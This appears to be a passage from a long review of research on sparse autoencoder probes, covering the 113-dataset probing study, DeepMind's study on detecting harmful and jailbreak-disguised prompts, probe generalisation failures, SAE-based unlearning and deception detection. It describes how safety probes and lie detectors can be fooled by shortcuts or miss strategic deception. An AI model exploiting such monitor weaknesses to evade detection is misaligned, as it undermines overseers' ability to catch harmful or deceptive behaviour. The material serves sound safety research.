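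Each SAE probe used k latents, chosen by difference in means. To decide which SAEs to use, the researchers first tried all those available for the layer. The number of latents in the SAE made little difference, but a larger k gave better probes, and so did a higher L0. This means that sparser SAEs were worse for probing, although sparsity was supposed to make latents useful. The researchers therefore took the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three sizes, roughly 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, and trained probes with k = 16 and k = 128.

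The team chose k and L0 using test scores, which they acknowledge is a slight leak. This favoured the SAEs, but the team also chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there.

### The quiver of arrows

With 113 datasets and several SAE probes, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some datasets by luck. If a researcher tests all the methods on a dataset and reports the highest test AUROC, adding another method can raise that maximum but can't lower it, so even a useless method will sometimes appear to help. In practice nobody can choose a method this way, because the test data represent cases the user has not seen yet.

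Kantamneni and colleagues designed a comparison that avoids this problem and called it the "quiver of arrows". The quiver is the set of methods that a practitioner has available, and each method is an arrow. The practitioner picks the method with the highest validation AUROC, and only then looks at its test AUROC. The team did this once with the baselines alone and once with the SAE probes added:

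gain = test AUROC of the pick from baselines and SAE probes − test AUROC of the pick from baselines alone

For example, suppose that logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner chooses the method with the higher validation score, so she switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.02 on the test data. If the SAE probe had instead scored 0.89 in validation and 0.91 on the test data, she would have kept logistic regression and gained nothing, even though the SAE probe was better on the test data. A new method therefore counts as an improvement only if it scores higher on both the validation and the test data.

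This test is demanding and may be slightly unfair to SAEs, because adding six SAE probes at once gives six chances for one of them to do well in validation by luck and displace a better baseline. The team recognised this and also compared the best SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe's average was lower in every condition, so the quiver method does not explain the negative result.

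### Plentiful data, scarce data and wrong labels

The team started with up to 1,024 training examples per dataset and balanced classes. When it added SAE probes to the methods it could choose from, one of them scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. This was unsurprising, because an SAE discards some of the information in the activation, and a dense probe trained on plenty of examples can find the right direction with little help.

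They then made the task harder in three ways. They reduced the number of training examples from 1,024 to 2 in 20 steps. They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in both the training and test data. They also flipped up to half of the training labels while keeping the test labels correct. Averaged over the datasets, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting.

SAE probes were chosen on up to 40 datasets in these conditions. With very few examples, many methods score perfectly in validation, and the team broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. With two or three examples, the team had none to spare for validation and had to choose using the training data. The results for the smallest training sets are therefore close to a direct comparison between SAE probes and baselines, and the SAE probes still brought no average gain.

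In the test with wrong labels, the team could not use the quiver, because the validation labels would have been wrong too. They instead compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe that used 128 latents from the 16,000-latent SAE. The SAE probe did better on many individual datasets but worse on average, and it struggled as the noise increased. Kantamneni and Engels had first reported the opposite, that the SAE probe's advantage grew with the noise.

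Better baselines cannot fully explain this reversal, because both comparisons used logistic regression. The comparisons also used different datasets and different SAE probes, the earlier of which used 100 latents from an SAE with 1 million. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels attribute the early wins mainly to having picked winners by their test scores. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell whether the SAE probe or the baseline would do better. An SAE probe may still be the better choice for some noisy datasets, but a practitioner would need some clean labels to find out which ones.

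The team repeated these experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from a different public collection, Llama Scope. The SAE probes did unusually well on a few datasets but gave no overall improvement in any of the four conditions. This makes it less likely that a defect in Gemma Scope caused the result. However, the Llama test used only one SAE, with an L0 of 55, and on Gemma a low L0 had been associated with worse probes.

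### Why a "living room" latent failed in French

To test the probes on unfamiliar data, the team trained them on eight of the datasets in the usual way, then tried them on 300 examples of a different kind. For three datasets about whether a text contains a certain phrase, they translated the text into another language. For three about historical figures, they altered the spelling or form of the names or replaced the people with cartoon characters. The other two tests came from an existing collection of unusually hard examples of grammar and logical inference. Logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe.

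The SAE probe was at a disadvantage here because the team used an SAE with an L0 of 114, although they had found that a higher L0 gave better probes. They chose this SAE because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of its latents, which let them investigate why the probe failed. They considered two explanations. The probe might have relied on latents that were only accidentally connected with the task, or on the right latents, which might not have worked on the new data.

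They tested the first explanation on three tasks where the SAE probe had done badly. For each task they took the eight latents with the largest difference in means and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them. Then o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, and the team removed the least relevant latents step by step. Cutting eight latents down to one improved the AUROC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on a task of judging whether a passage answers a question. For recognising politicians, the probe needed all eight latents. Even where removing latents helped, it recovered only a small part of what the probe had lost on the new data.

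The remaining possible cause was the latents themselves. One latent seemed ideal for the "living room" task, with the description "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". This latent alone had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 on the French translations. The team had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and did not fire on the French one at all. The description did not mention that the latent detected an English phrase.

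In their first post, Kantamneni and Engels had found a similar latent for "control group". It identified the English phrase perfectly but did not fire on the Spanish, German or French equivalents. They attributed this to the Gemma SAEs' mostly English training data. Logistic regression was also trained only on English examples of the phrases, yet it did much better than the SAE probes on the translations. Layer 20 must therefore contain some information about these phrases that carries over between languages and that the SAE probes did not use.

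This seems to contradict Anthropic's result, in which latents did better than raw activations on translated prompts. The experiments used different models, SAEs, tasks and ways of combining tokens, and any of these differences might explain the conflict. One possibility is that Anthropic's SAE, which was trained on text that was 90% biology, learned latents for biological topics that did not depend on the language. If so, an SAE may generalise well in a field that its training data cover thoroughly, but a general-purpose SAE such as those in Gemma Scope cannot be expected to do the same.

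The relevance rankings were also unreliable. The latent described as responding to laboratory equipment, which o1 ranked last for the "living room" task, had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French text, at 0.65. The team did not find out whether the description was wrong or the French examples had some accidental property that the latent picked up.

### Combining all the tokens

So far the probes had used only the last token, as in most probing studies. In a long text, the evidence for a concept may appear much earlier, and Anthropic's latents had beaten raw activations only with max-pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with max-pooled SAE probes. These beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of the datasets in this test, up from 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token.

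Part of this improvement came from comparing a probe that used the whole text with one that did not. Anthropic had avoided this mismatch by max-pooling the raw activations too, but Kantamneni and colleagues argue that doing so makes a poor baseline. A latent is supposed to have a meaning of its own, so its highest value in a text is informative. The individual entries of an activation usually have no such meaning. If one token's activation is (1, −1) and another's is (−1, 1), max-pooling gives (1, 1), which points in a direction that neither token had. Kantamneni's team says that max-pooling raw activations works poorly, but its published table of results has no column for this method.

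A fairer baseline learns which tokens to use. The team trained an attention-pooled probe, which has two directions, q and v:

weight of token t: aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

score: Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ)

The dot product with q determines how much each token counts, and the weights add up to 1. The dot product with v measures the evidence for the concept at that token. The probe depends almost entirely on one token if q weights it very strongly, and averages over all tokens equally if q is zero. Because v applies to the whole activation, the probe can still detect a concept along any direction.

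The team then used validation data to choose between last-token and pooled versions of both the SAE probes and the baselines. The SAE probes' share of wins fell from 19.6% to 8.7%. The table shows the AUROC on four of the tasks where max-pooling had put the SAE probe ahead.

| Task | Last-token baseline | Max-pooled SAE probe | Attention-pooled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
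| Names of places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Tweets that express happiness | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Texts about digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

The new baseline beat the SAE probe on the first two tasks, matched it on the third, and closed only about half the gap on the fourth.

These percentages rest on few datasets. The paper's text describes a random selection of 60, but its table lists 46, and the three figures correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is therefore a difference of five datasets. The comparison was also uneven, because only the baselines got attention pooling. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention pooling might help latents as well as raw activations, so an attention-pooled SAE probe might have reversed part of the drop.

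Gallifant and colleagues had reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets. They pooled latents over all tokens, used every latent in the SAE, and set each one to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the baselines in that study used only a single token. They also found that converting latents to ones and zeros made the SAE probes worse in their own pooled test.

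### Finding faults in datasets

A probe built from latents also lets its user look up what the latents respond to. Kantamneni and colleagues found the best single latent for each dataset and had GPT-4o describe it. Some descriptions made good sense. The best latent for spam (AUROC 0.907) responded to the language of text messages, and the best one for fake news (0.968) responded to conspiracy theories and secretive organisations.

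Other latents had descriptions that did not match the task. On headlines from the Obama presidency, a latent for strings of numbers scored 0.782, though it has no obvious connection with Obama. On three sets of news articles, a latent described as responding to mathematical and programming notation scored about 0.99, and the team concluded that it was responding to the length of the text. The best latent for places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its description, "names of researchers and scientific authors", was wrong.

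The team looked closely at two datasets. One contains texts by people and by ChatGPT, and a single latent could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.82. The latent's description mentioned statistical data, but the latent fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The team counted the last tokens of the texts and found that ChatGPT's ended in a full stop more often and the human ones in a space. A probe could therefore score well on this dataset without learning anything about how people and ChatGPT write.

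At first they believed they could have found this only with an SAE. Nanda then suggested running the baseline, a logistic regression probe, over ordinary text to see which tokens scored highest. They did so on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation, so the baseline would have led to the same discovery.

The other dataset, CoLA, is a well-known collection of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent in the largest SAE seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76. The team examined sentences that activated the latent but were labeled grammatical, and many looked ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". Here too, logistic regression could also find apparent labeling errors. The sentences where its predictions most confidently contradicted the labels included "Rub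 the cloth on the baby torn", and "An example of these substances be tobacco" ranked near the top for both methods.

To estimate how many CoLA labels were wrong, the team had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority verdict, which differed from the label for about 25% of them. CoLA's creators had found 13% disagreement in a similar check with human judges. The language models were probably too strict in some cases. They rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is literary but correct English. In the first version of the experiment, the instructions also told them to reject sentences with faulty punctuation.

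The team then compared three classifiers trained on the original labels: logistic regression, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and the single latent. All three were about equally accurate when measured against the majority verdicts. But on the sentences where the verdict contradicted the CoLA label, the single latent did best, the SAE probe came second, and logistic regression did much worse. This is the only comparison in the CoLA study where an SAE kept its advantage over the baseline. In their first post, Kantamneni and Engels had explained this advantage by saying that a single latent cannot adapt to the wrong labels.

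That explanation is plausible, but the advantage means less than it appears to. A classifier that had learned the original labels perfectly would, by definition, get every disputed sentence wrong. Since the three classifiers were about equally accurate overall, the latent must have made more mistakes than the others on the remaining sentences. If a quarter of the labels are in dispute, a lead of 30 percentage points on that quarter implies a deficit of about 10 points on the rest. The latent would help someone find suspicious labels to check by hand, but it was not a more accurate grammar classifier.

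Kantamneni and colleagues see two advantages for SAEs in this kind of work. Websites such as Neuronpedia already have descriptions and examples for many latents, so an investigation takes much less effort. SAEs also split a probe's evidence into separate parts. Running a linear probe over ordinary text shows only what its single direction responds to most, and Kantamneni and colleagues think this could miss an accidental pattern that was the second or third most important. They did not test this. They suggest a benchmark in which people have to find such patterns in a limited time, and they think SAEs might do better on it.

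### Newer kinds of SAE

The poor results might have reflected a technique that was still improving, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024, which trains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The designs in between included JumpReLU and TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents for each token. All the SAEs had about 16,000 latents and worked on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each design, the team used the L0 with the best average test score.

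The newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was much smaller than the variation in the results and was not statistically significant. Over the same period, the designs had become better at reconstructing activations at a given sparsity. Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness, and they would like SAEs to be trained directly for some downstream purpose, even if this makes reconstruction slightly worse. Later researchers ran newer SAEs on the same 113 datasets.

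### How much the result covers

Kantamneni and Engels added a note to the original post saying that their results were now "substantially more negative", and removed the cheerful title. They recalled that several times an SAE result had looked promising, but the improvement disappeared when they worked harder on the baseline. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines and found this discouraging, but they came to think that a careful negative result was also a contribution. They also thought it reasonable to keep working towards a better form of SAE, as long as people did not confuse this with evidence that existing SAEs were useful.

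The paper presents the study as a single data point and does not claim to refute SAEs in general. It acknowledges that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and raises the possibility that even a set of latents that matched the model's true concepts would give a probe only a slight advantage. This could be tested on small models that play board games, where researchers know what the model ought to represent.

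A commenter on their follow-up post took this point further and asked whether even a perfect SAE would pass the test. Some of the concepts may have no direction of their own at layer 20, or at any layer. For example, a model may not work out whether one half of a text implies the other unless someone asks it to. A dense probe can still detect such a concept by combining thousands of weak clues, while a sparse probe can combine at most 128. Other concepts may consist of many simpler ones, which a perfect SAE would represent with separate latents. The commenter proposed selecting the layer for each method as well. Another commenter agreed that the fixed layer favoured the baselines somewhat, but did not expect it to make much difference.

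The objection is a good one for the harder tasks, so a loss on logical implication is weak evidence about the SAE's quality. It does not explain the failure on "living room", a simple concept. The SAE had a latent for "living room" that worked almost perfectly in English, but a linear probe at the same layer, trained on the same English sentences, transferred much better to the translated text.

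## March 2025: DeepMind's test on detecting harmful requests

Kantamneni and colleagues used only eight of their 113 datasets to test SAE probes on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team focused on this condition in its own study, which Smith and colleagues published in March 2025. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies. The DeepMind team wanted a task that other people cared about, that they could score objectively, and on which SAEs might outperform other methods. They chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat model, including prompts that disguise what the user wants.

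### Why a few latents might generalise better

Smith and colleagues say a probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training set. Noise is specific to the individual training examples and disappears on new examples from the same source. An accidental correlation, such as a difference in formatting, holds throughout that source but not in others. The true signal also holds in other sources. Adding more examples from the same source helps a probe ignore noise but not accidental correlations, because the new examples contain them too.

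The team expected that limiting a probe to a few latents would help it ignore accidental correlations. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, together with the kind of language people use to try to get round a model's safeguards. A good SAE would have a latent, or a small group of latents, for each of these, and a sparse probe could rely on those instead of the accidental correlations. The team therefore hoped that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar data, though not on familiar data.

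### Disguised requests and harmless lookalikes

The experiment used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where probing was most reliable. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The team drew the out-of-distribution (OOD) set from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests; OR-Bench, which includes toxic-looking prompts that models often refuse by mistake; and an internal set of chat data.

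The team then made both classes harder to recognise. They hid some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks, most of which asked the model to play a role. Four jailbreaks appeared in training and two others only in the OOD set. Where possible, the team put the weaker jailbreaks in the training set so that the probes would be tested on stronger ones. A disguised request kept the label "harmful" even if the model complied, so the probe had to detect what the user wanted rather than predict whether the model would refuse.

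The team added harmless examples by keeping the text of existing prompts but changing the task. In the training set, the model might have to count the words in a harmful request, or skip the request in a numbered list of ordinary instructions. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) set, it had to repeat the text in capitals or find synonyms for its main words. A probe that responds only to alarming words would wrongly flag all of these examples. With the additions, the dataset had 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 OOD examples.

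The team also had to decide which token to probe. Max-pooling worked best, but probing only the token that marks the end of the user's turn worked almost as well. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had gained much more from max-pooling in Anthropic's biology experiment. Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemma gathers information about a prompt's harmfulness at the end-of-turn token, which would leave little for max-pooling to add.

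### Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data

The first results were disappointing, and the team wondered whether the SAEs were at fault. Google DeepMind had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model on that model's activations, but those activations came from ordinary pretraining data formatted as user prompts, with no replies written by the model. The SAEs might therefore have missed concepts that occur mainly in conversations.

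As remedies, the team tried training new SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuning existing SAEs on it. Both improved the SAE probes, and neither was clearly better than the other. The team fine-tuned SAEs for the main experiment because that took less work, and it recommends fine-tuning to others who need an SAE for a chat model.

Several variations made no clear difference. In one, the team reset some of the latents to random values before fine-tuning, in case the existing latents were all "taken" and could not adapt to new concepts. In another, they added the prompts used to train the probes to the SAE's own training data, repeating them several times in some runs. This should have helped if the SAEs had failed only because they had seen too few prompts of this kind. But Smith and colleagues warn that their setup may have been too noisy to reveal small differences, which a larger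 set of test prompts might show.

Resetting latents also lowered the auto-interpretation scores in some cases, although the same SAEs still made better probes than the originals. The scores may have fallen because fine-tuning was short, so the reset latents had less training than the ones they replaced. The team weighted the scores by how often each latent fires. With an ordinary average, an SAE could score well by having many rare latents that are easy to describe, even if most of its activations came from a few incomprehensible ones. Even with the weighting, the scores were a poor guide to which SAE would do better at the task.

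### The results

The dense probe was almost perfect. Its AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the OOD set.

No single latent in the original SAEs came close to the dense probe, and single-latent probes did not fit the training set. Fine-tuning the SAEs improved the results considerably, and in some cases the best latent came close to the dense probe. The team then tried probes with 2 to 50 latents. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that fitting the training data took about 20 latents, although in their detailed results most of the gap closes from 5 onwards. These probes also did well on new examples from the same sources, but they did distinctly worse on the OOD set, where the dense probe performed almost as well as before. The team had predicted that probes using a good SAE would generalise better to the OOD set than the dense probe.

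The method of choosing the latents does not seem to explain the failure. The team got similar results whether it chose them by difference in means, as Kantamneni and colleagues had done, or by fitting a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Fine-tuning the SAEs closed about half the gap to the dense probe and helped most when L0 was low. In an exchange that Sam Marks copied to the forum LessWrong, Nanda later wrote that he would have been content with a result slightly below the dense probe's, but that he saw the actual gap as a failure to find the right concepts.

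The team tested whether the SAEs had lost relevant information by training a dense probe on each SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. This has no use as a practical method, but it removes the limit on the number of latents. The table shows how much worse this probe did than the ordinary dense probe. Smith and colleagues do not name the measure, but it is presumably AUROC, as in their other results.

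| SAE | Loss on training examples | Loss on new examples from the same sources | Loss on the OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data, the reconstructions were nearly as good as the original activations. But on the OOD set, they lowered the AUROC by 0.048, to about 0.95. At that level, the probe would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the ordinary dense probe. Someone who tested the SAE only on familiar data would not have noticed the problem.

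Fine-tuning closed about half the gap for the sparse probes but reduced the OOD loss by only about a fifth. It may therefore have helped mainly by collecting the relevant information in fewer latents, and to a lesser extent by preserving more of it.

### The question-mark latent

The SAEs did help the team find a fault in the data. In an early version of the experiment, the team looked at the latents that best separated the HarmBench prompts from the Alpaca prompts. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that only Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A classifier could therefore label many of the prompts correctly without detecting harm. There were other differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these patterns by making the formatting of the two datasets more alike.

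The correction helped the dense probe too, because it had been trained on the same data and could have learned the same patterns. Suppose a dense probe adds 1 to a prompt's score for signs of harm and subtracts 1 if the prompt is a question. This works well in the flawed training data, because no harmful prompt there is a question. In new data, however, a harmful question would score 1 − 1 = 0, so the probe could not tell it apart from a harmless instruction, which also scores 0. Without questions in the training data, training would push the probe towards relying on signs of harm alone.

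Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because an SAE had helped to clean the data, which also benefited the linear probes. They were not sure they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues had used a dense probe to find similar faults in data, and the DeepMind team thought this would probably have worked here too.

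An SAE can help find faults like this one even if nobody has trained an SAE for the model the final probe will run on. The fault was in the prompts, so a team could look for such faults with Gemma 2 and its public SAEs, then train the final probe on a larger model.

### Four possible explanations

Both kinds of probe were nearly perfect on new examples from the training sources, so noise cannot explain the difference on the out-of-distribution set. The sparse probes must have relied more on accidental correlations or captured less of the true signal. Smith and colleagues offer four possible reasons, with different implications for SAEs.

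One explanation is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. In that case, a sparse probe would not detect it well even with a perfect SAE, which would have one latent for every concept the model uses. This explanation would count most heavily against SAEs as a method, because people want to detect concepts like harmful intent, and better training would not help. A version less damaging to SAEs is that "harmful" is a vague category that depends on the values of the people labeling the prompts. But then it is surprising that a dense probe trained on some datasets did so well on others.

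Alternatively, the basic concepts may exist, but the latents for them may be imprecise. A latent for violence might miss some kinds of violence and respond to a few unrelated things. The SAE may also lack some of the directions, so the probe has to approximate them with the latents it has. Either fault would count against current SAEs, but better training might correct it.

The results on reconstructions are evidence that faults of this kind contributed to the sparse probes' failure. The probe on the reconstruction could use all the latents, so its drop in performance did not come from being restricted to a few. The SAE must have distorted or discarded something that the dense probe relied on. These results do not show how much of the sparse probes' failure this explains, and harmful intent could also be too complicated for a few latents to capture.

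The last explanation is that an SAE's latents for accidental patterns, such as the question-mark latent, may be just as clean as its latents for the true signal. Making a probe sparse would then not make it more likely to use the true signal, and the original argument for sparse probes would fail even with a good SAE. Smith and colleagues point out that a person could remove the misleading latents by hand, which would make SAE probes promising again. But the team had, in effect, already done something similar by cleaning the data.

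In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) later found many latents of this kind. He collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained classifiers on SAE latents, leaving out one dataset at a time. He counted a latent as a dataset-dependent shortcut if leaving out a single dataset cut its weight by more than half. Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. Removing the 14 from the Llama classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents made up for them. His classifiers could use every latent, so a probe limited to 20 might have less redundancy, but removing suspicious latents by hand looks harder than it sounds.

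Smith and colleagues guess that a mixture of the four explanations is correct. Their experiment gives no way of measuring the share of each.

### A near-perfect baseline and a single task

The dense probe had an AUROC of about 0.999, so an SAE probe could have matched it but not noticeably beaten it. The hypothesis was that SAE probes would do better where accidental patterns mislead a dense probe. Such patterns hardly misled the dense probe in this test, partly because the team had removed some of them. The result is good evidence that the SAE probes failed at something a simpler method could do, but much weaker evidence about cases in which dense probes fail.

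Such cases are common in the detection of harmful prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last layer's activations. Accuracy was above 98% on familiar data but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on most of the unfamiliar datasets. They also used DeepMind's pair of sources, Alpaca and HarmBench. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the HarmBench prompts while keeping the structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. A classifier for Llama-3.1-8B labelled only 21% of the altered prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 98%. The classifier had evidently learned the style of the requests, much as DeepMind's early probes could have learned to detect question marks.

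These figures are accuracies, which depend on the cut-off, so they are not directly comparable with DeepMind's AUROC. But a bad cut-off cannot explain all of the failures. One classifier for Gemma-3-27B flagged none of the HarmBench prompts, yet it flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in another dataset. The flagged prompts all scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so the AUROC for this pair of datasets cannot have been above about 0.90.

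In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) finds that dense probes are far from perfect on a similar task. He trained probes for four models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless questions use alarming words, such as asking how to kill a Python process. On types of XSTest prompt left out of training, the average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93. On prompts from OR-Bench, one of DeepMind's OOD sources, it was 0.67 to 0.84. A classifier that used only the text of the prompts reached 0.64. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not.

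DeepMind's training data probably account for much of the difference. The team had about nine times as many training examples, and their harmless examples included harmful text wrapped in innocent tasks, so a probe that relied on alarming words would have done badly in training. Tsatsos also used models without chat training, which may represent harmful intent less clearly. He recommends testing a text-only classifier alongside every probe. Smith and colleagues' results don't include such a classifier, so it is unclear how much of the near-perfect score depended on reading the model's activations.

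In January 2026, several of the same DeepMind researchers described a harder version of the problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble legitimate questions about computer security (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Probes trained on short prompts did not generalise well to long ones. New probe designs handled long prompts, but jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult.

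The result also depends on the task and model. Fomin's test on whole unseen datasets gave an SAE more room to improve on the dense probe, whose AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 on familiar sources to 0.912. The classifier on SAE latents still did worse, at 0.838. The two classifiers used different layers, but that does not explain the gap, because a dense probe on the SAE's layer was slightly more accurate than the one Fomin reported. On Gemma-3-27B, the classifier on SAE latents did better, with an accuracy of 76.2% compared with 68.3% for the dense probe. The SAE classifiers could use all the latents, so these results do not test sparse probes, but the Gemma result does contradict any general rule that SAE latents transfer less well than raw activations.

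Other tasks have also given mixed results. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tests how well probes detect whether a question is answerable. On familiar data, the best SAE latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 and linear probes about 0.9. On unfamiliar datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely, and a few latents matched the linear probe on one dataset. The DeepMind team did not claim that its own result would hold for every kind of unfamiliar data, and it did not consider that experiment alone enough reason to change its research plans.

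## Why the DeepMind team scaled back, and what it did next

The team announced its change of plans in the March 2025 post that reported the experiment on harmful requests. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were deprioritising fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs, "for the moment" and would explore other directions. They kept SAEs as one of their tools and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them.

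The team still expected SAEs to help in some situations, above all when a model does something puzzling and nobody has a hypothesis about the cause. It wrote that it did not think SAEs were useless and did not want everyone to stop working on them. But it thought they were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and quite possibly never would. It thought the same of close relatives of SAEs such as transcoders, which learn to imitate the computation inside a layer, and crosscoders, which share one set of latents between several layers or models.

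The team could imagine returning to SAEs if it found an important and tractable research direction, or if others made significant progress on the main problems. It advised people who stayed in the area to spend much less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, and instead to find out what limits SAEs' performance on downstream tasks or look for ways to train them with much less compute.

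### The argument for changing course

The team's reasoning, spread over the post and Nanda's later comments, comes to this:

1. A tool that will one day help with hard goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, should already let researchers do something new today.
2. In fair comparisons on several tasks, SAEs did worse than simpler methods.
3. The few clear successes came mostly from narrow or contrived tasks.
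4. If SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, good uses would be easier to find.

Smith and colleagues thought the field's large investment in SAEs made most sense if SAEs might make everything else in interpretability much easier. An occasionally useful tool does not justify as much work. Someone can therefore accept that SAEs have good uses and still agree that too many people were working on them.

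The experiment on harmful requests mattered less to the decision than its prominence in the post suggests. Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". In the exchange that Marks copied to LessWrong, Nanda repeated that he had not changed his mind "solely off of our OOD probing work". He also cited the failures on other tasks, the defects researchers had found in SAEs, and how narrow the successes were. He admitted that the probing result had been more emotionally salient.

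Members of the team disagreed about how much that result should count. Arthur Conmy, who helped run the experiments, wrote that he had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general and now worked mostly on evaluations and on uses of model internals. He still thought that SAEs were underperforming given how much the field had invested in them.

### Unlearning, deception and regular expressions

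Besides its own experiment, the team cited the AxBench result on steering, the 113-dataset study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and work on unlearning. Unlearning means making a model lose a particular body of knowledge, such as biology that could help someone build a weapon. A good method makes the model fail questions on that subject while it still answers questions on others.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma chat models. They used WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a benchmark that tests knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, and changed the values of latents that responded to biology. Setting these latents to zero, which removes each one's contribution fᵢdᵢ from the activation, did not work. They had to multiply each latent's value by a negative number, which reverses the direction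 of its contribution. If a latent has the value 2 and the multiplier is −10, the activation changes by −22dᵢ, compared with −2dᵢ when the latent is set to zero.

A plausible explanation is that other latents, or the part of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild, carry much of the same information, so removing one latent leaves the model with enough to answer the question. If so, the method steers the model away from a subject more than it deletes knowledge of it.

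Changing a single biology latent could make the models fail some of the questions, with minimal side effects in other fields. To cover several topics, Farrell and colleagues had to change several latents at once, and the side effects were then at least as large as those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an existing method based on fine-tuning. They concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve before SAEs could compete. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends a more positive view. It appeared in the same month as DeepMind's announcement, so the unlearning result was already in dispute at that time.

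Smith and colleagues also thought that failed applications of this kind could be used to measure later progress. SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs, includes a test based on Farrell's set-up.

The team relied on Apollo Research's finding that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes, though Smith and colleagues don't say by how much. Deception is closer than most benchmark concepts to what the team ultimately cares about, but it is also harder to test. In December 2025 the team warned that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. A comparison on such a benchmark would show which method is better at finding admissions, which may not be the one that is better at detecting strategic deception.

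The team's main example of a success with a clear baseline was a study in which Karvonen and colleagues stopped a model from writing regular expressions, which are compact patterns for searching text. Smith and colleagues gave this limited weight because "is a regex" is a fairly simple concept that an SAE can probably capture easily. Regular expressions contain many distinctive brackets and symbols, whereas a harmful request can look like any other request.

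That is a good reason not to generalise from regular expressions to harmful intent. But the team counted the SAEs' poor steering on AxBench as evidence against them, even though many of the AxBench concepts, such as references to rental services, were at least as narrow. If simple concepts are too easy for success to mean much, failure on them should be more serious. This could make the AxBench result worse for SAEs, or it could mean that we can learn little about abstract concepts from either result.

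Smith and colleagues also listed some "signs of life". Researchers had used SAEs for unlearning in image-generating diffusion models, auditing language models, and forming hypotheses about labelled collections of text.

### Absorption and other defects

The team's other evidence came from the SAEs themselves. Smith and colleagues noted that typing an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia activates latents that don't match a clear explanation. They thought several known defects kept SAEs from finding a model's true concepts, and they doubted that better training could fix them all.

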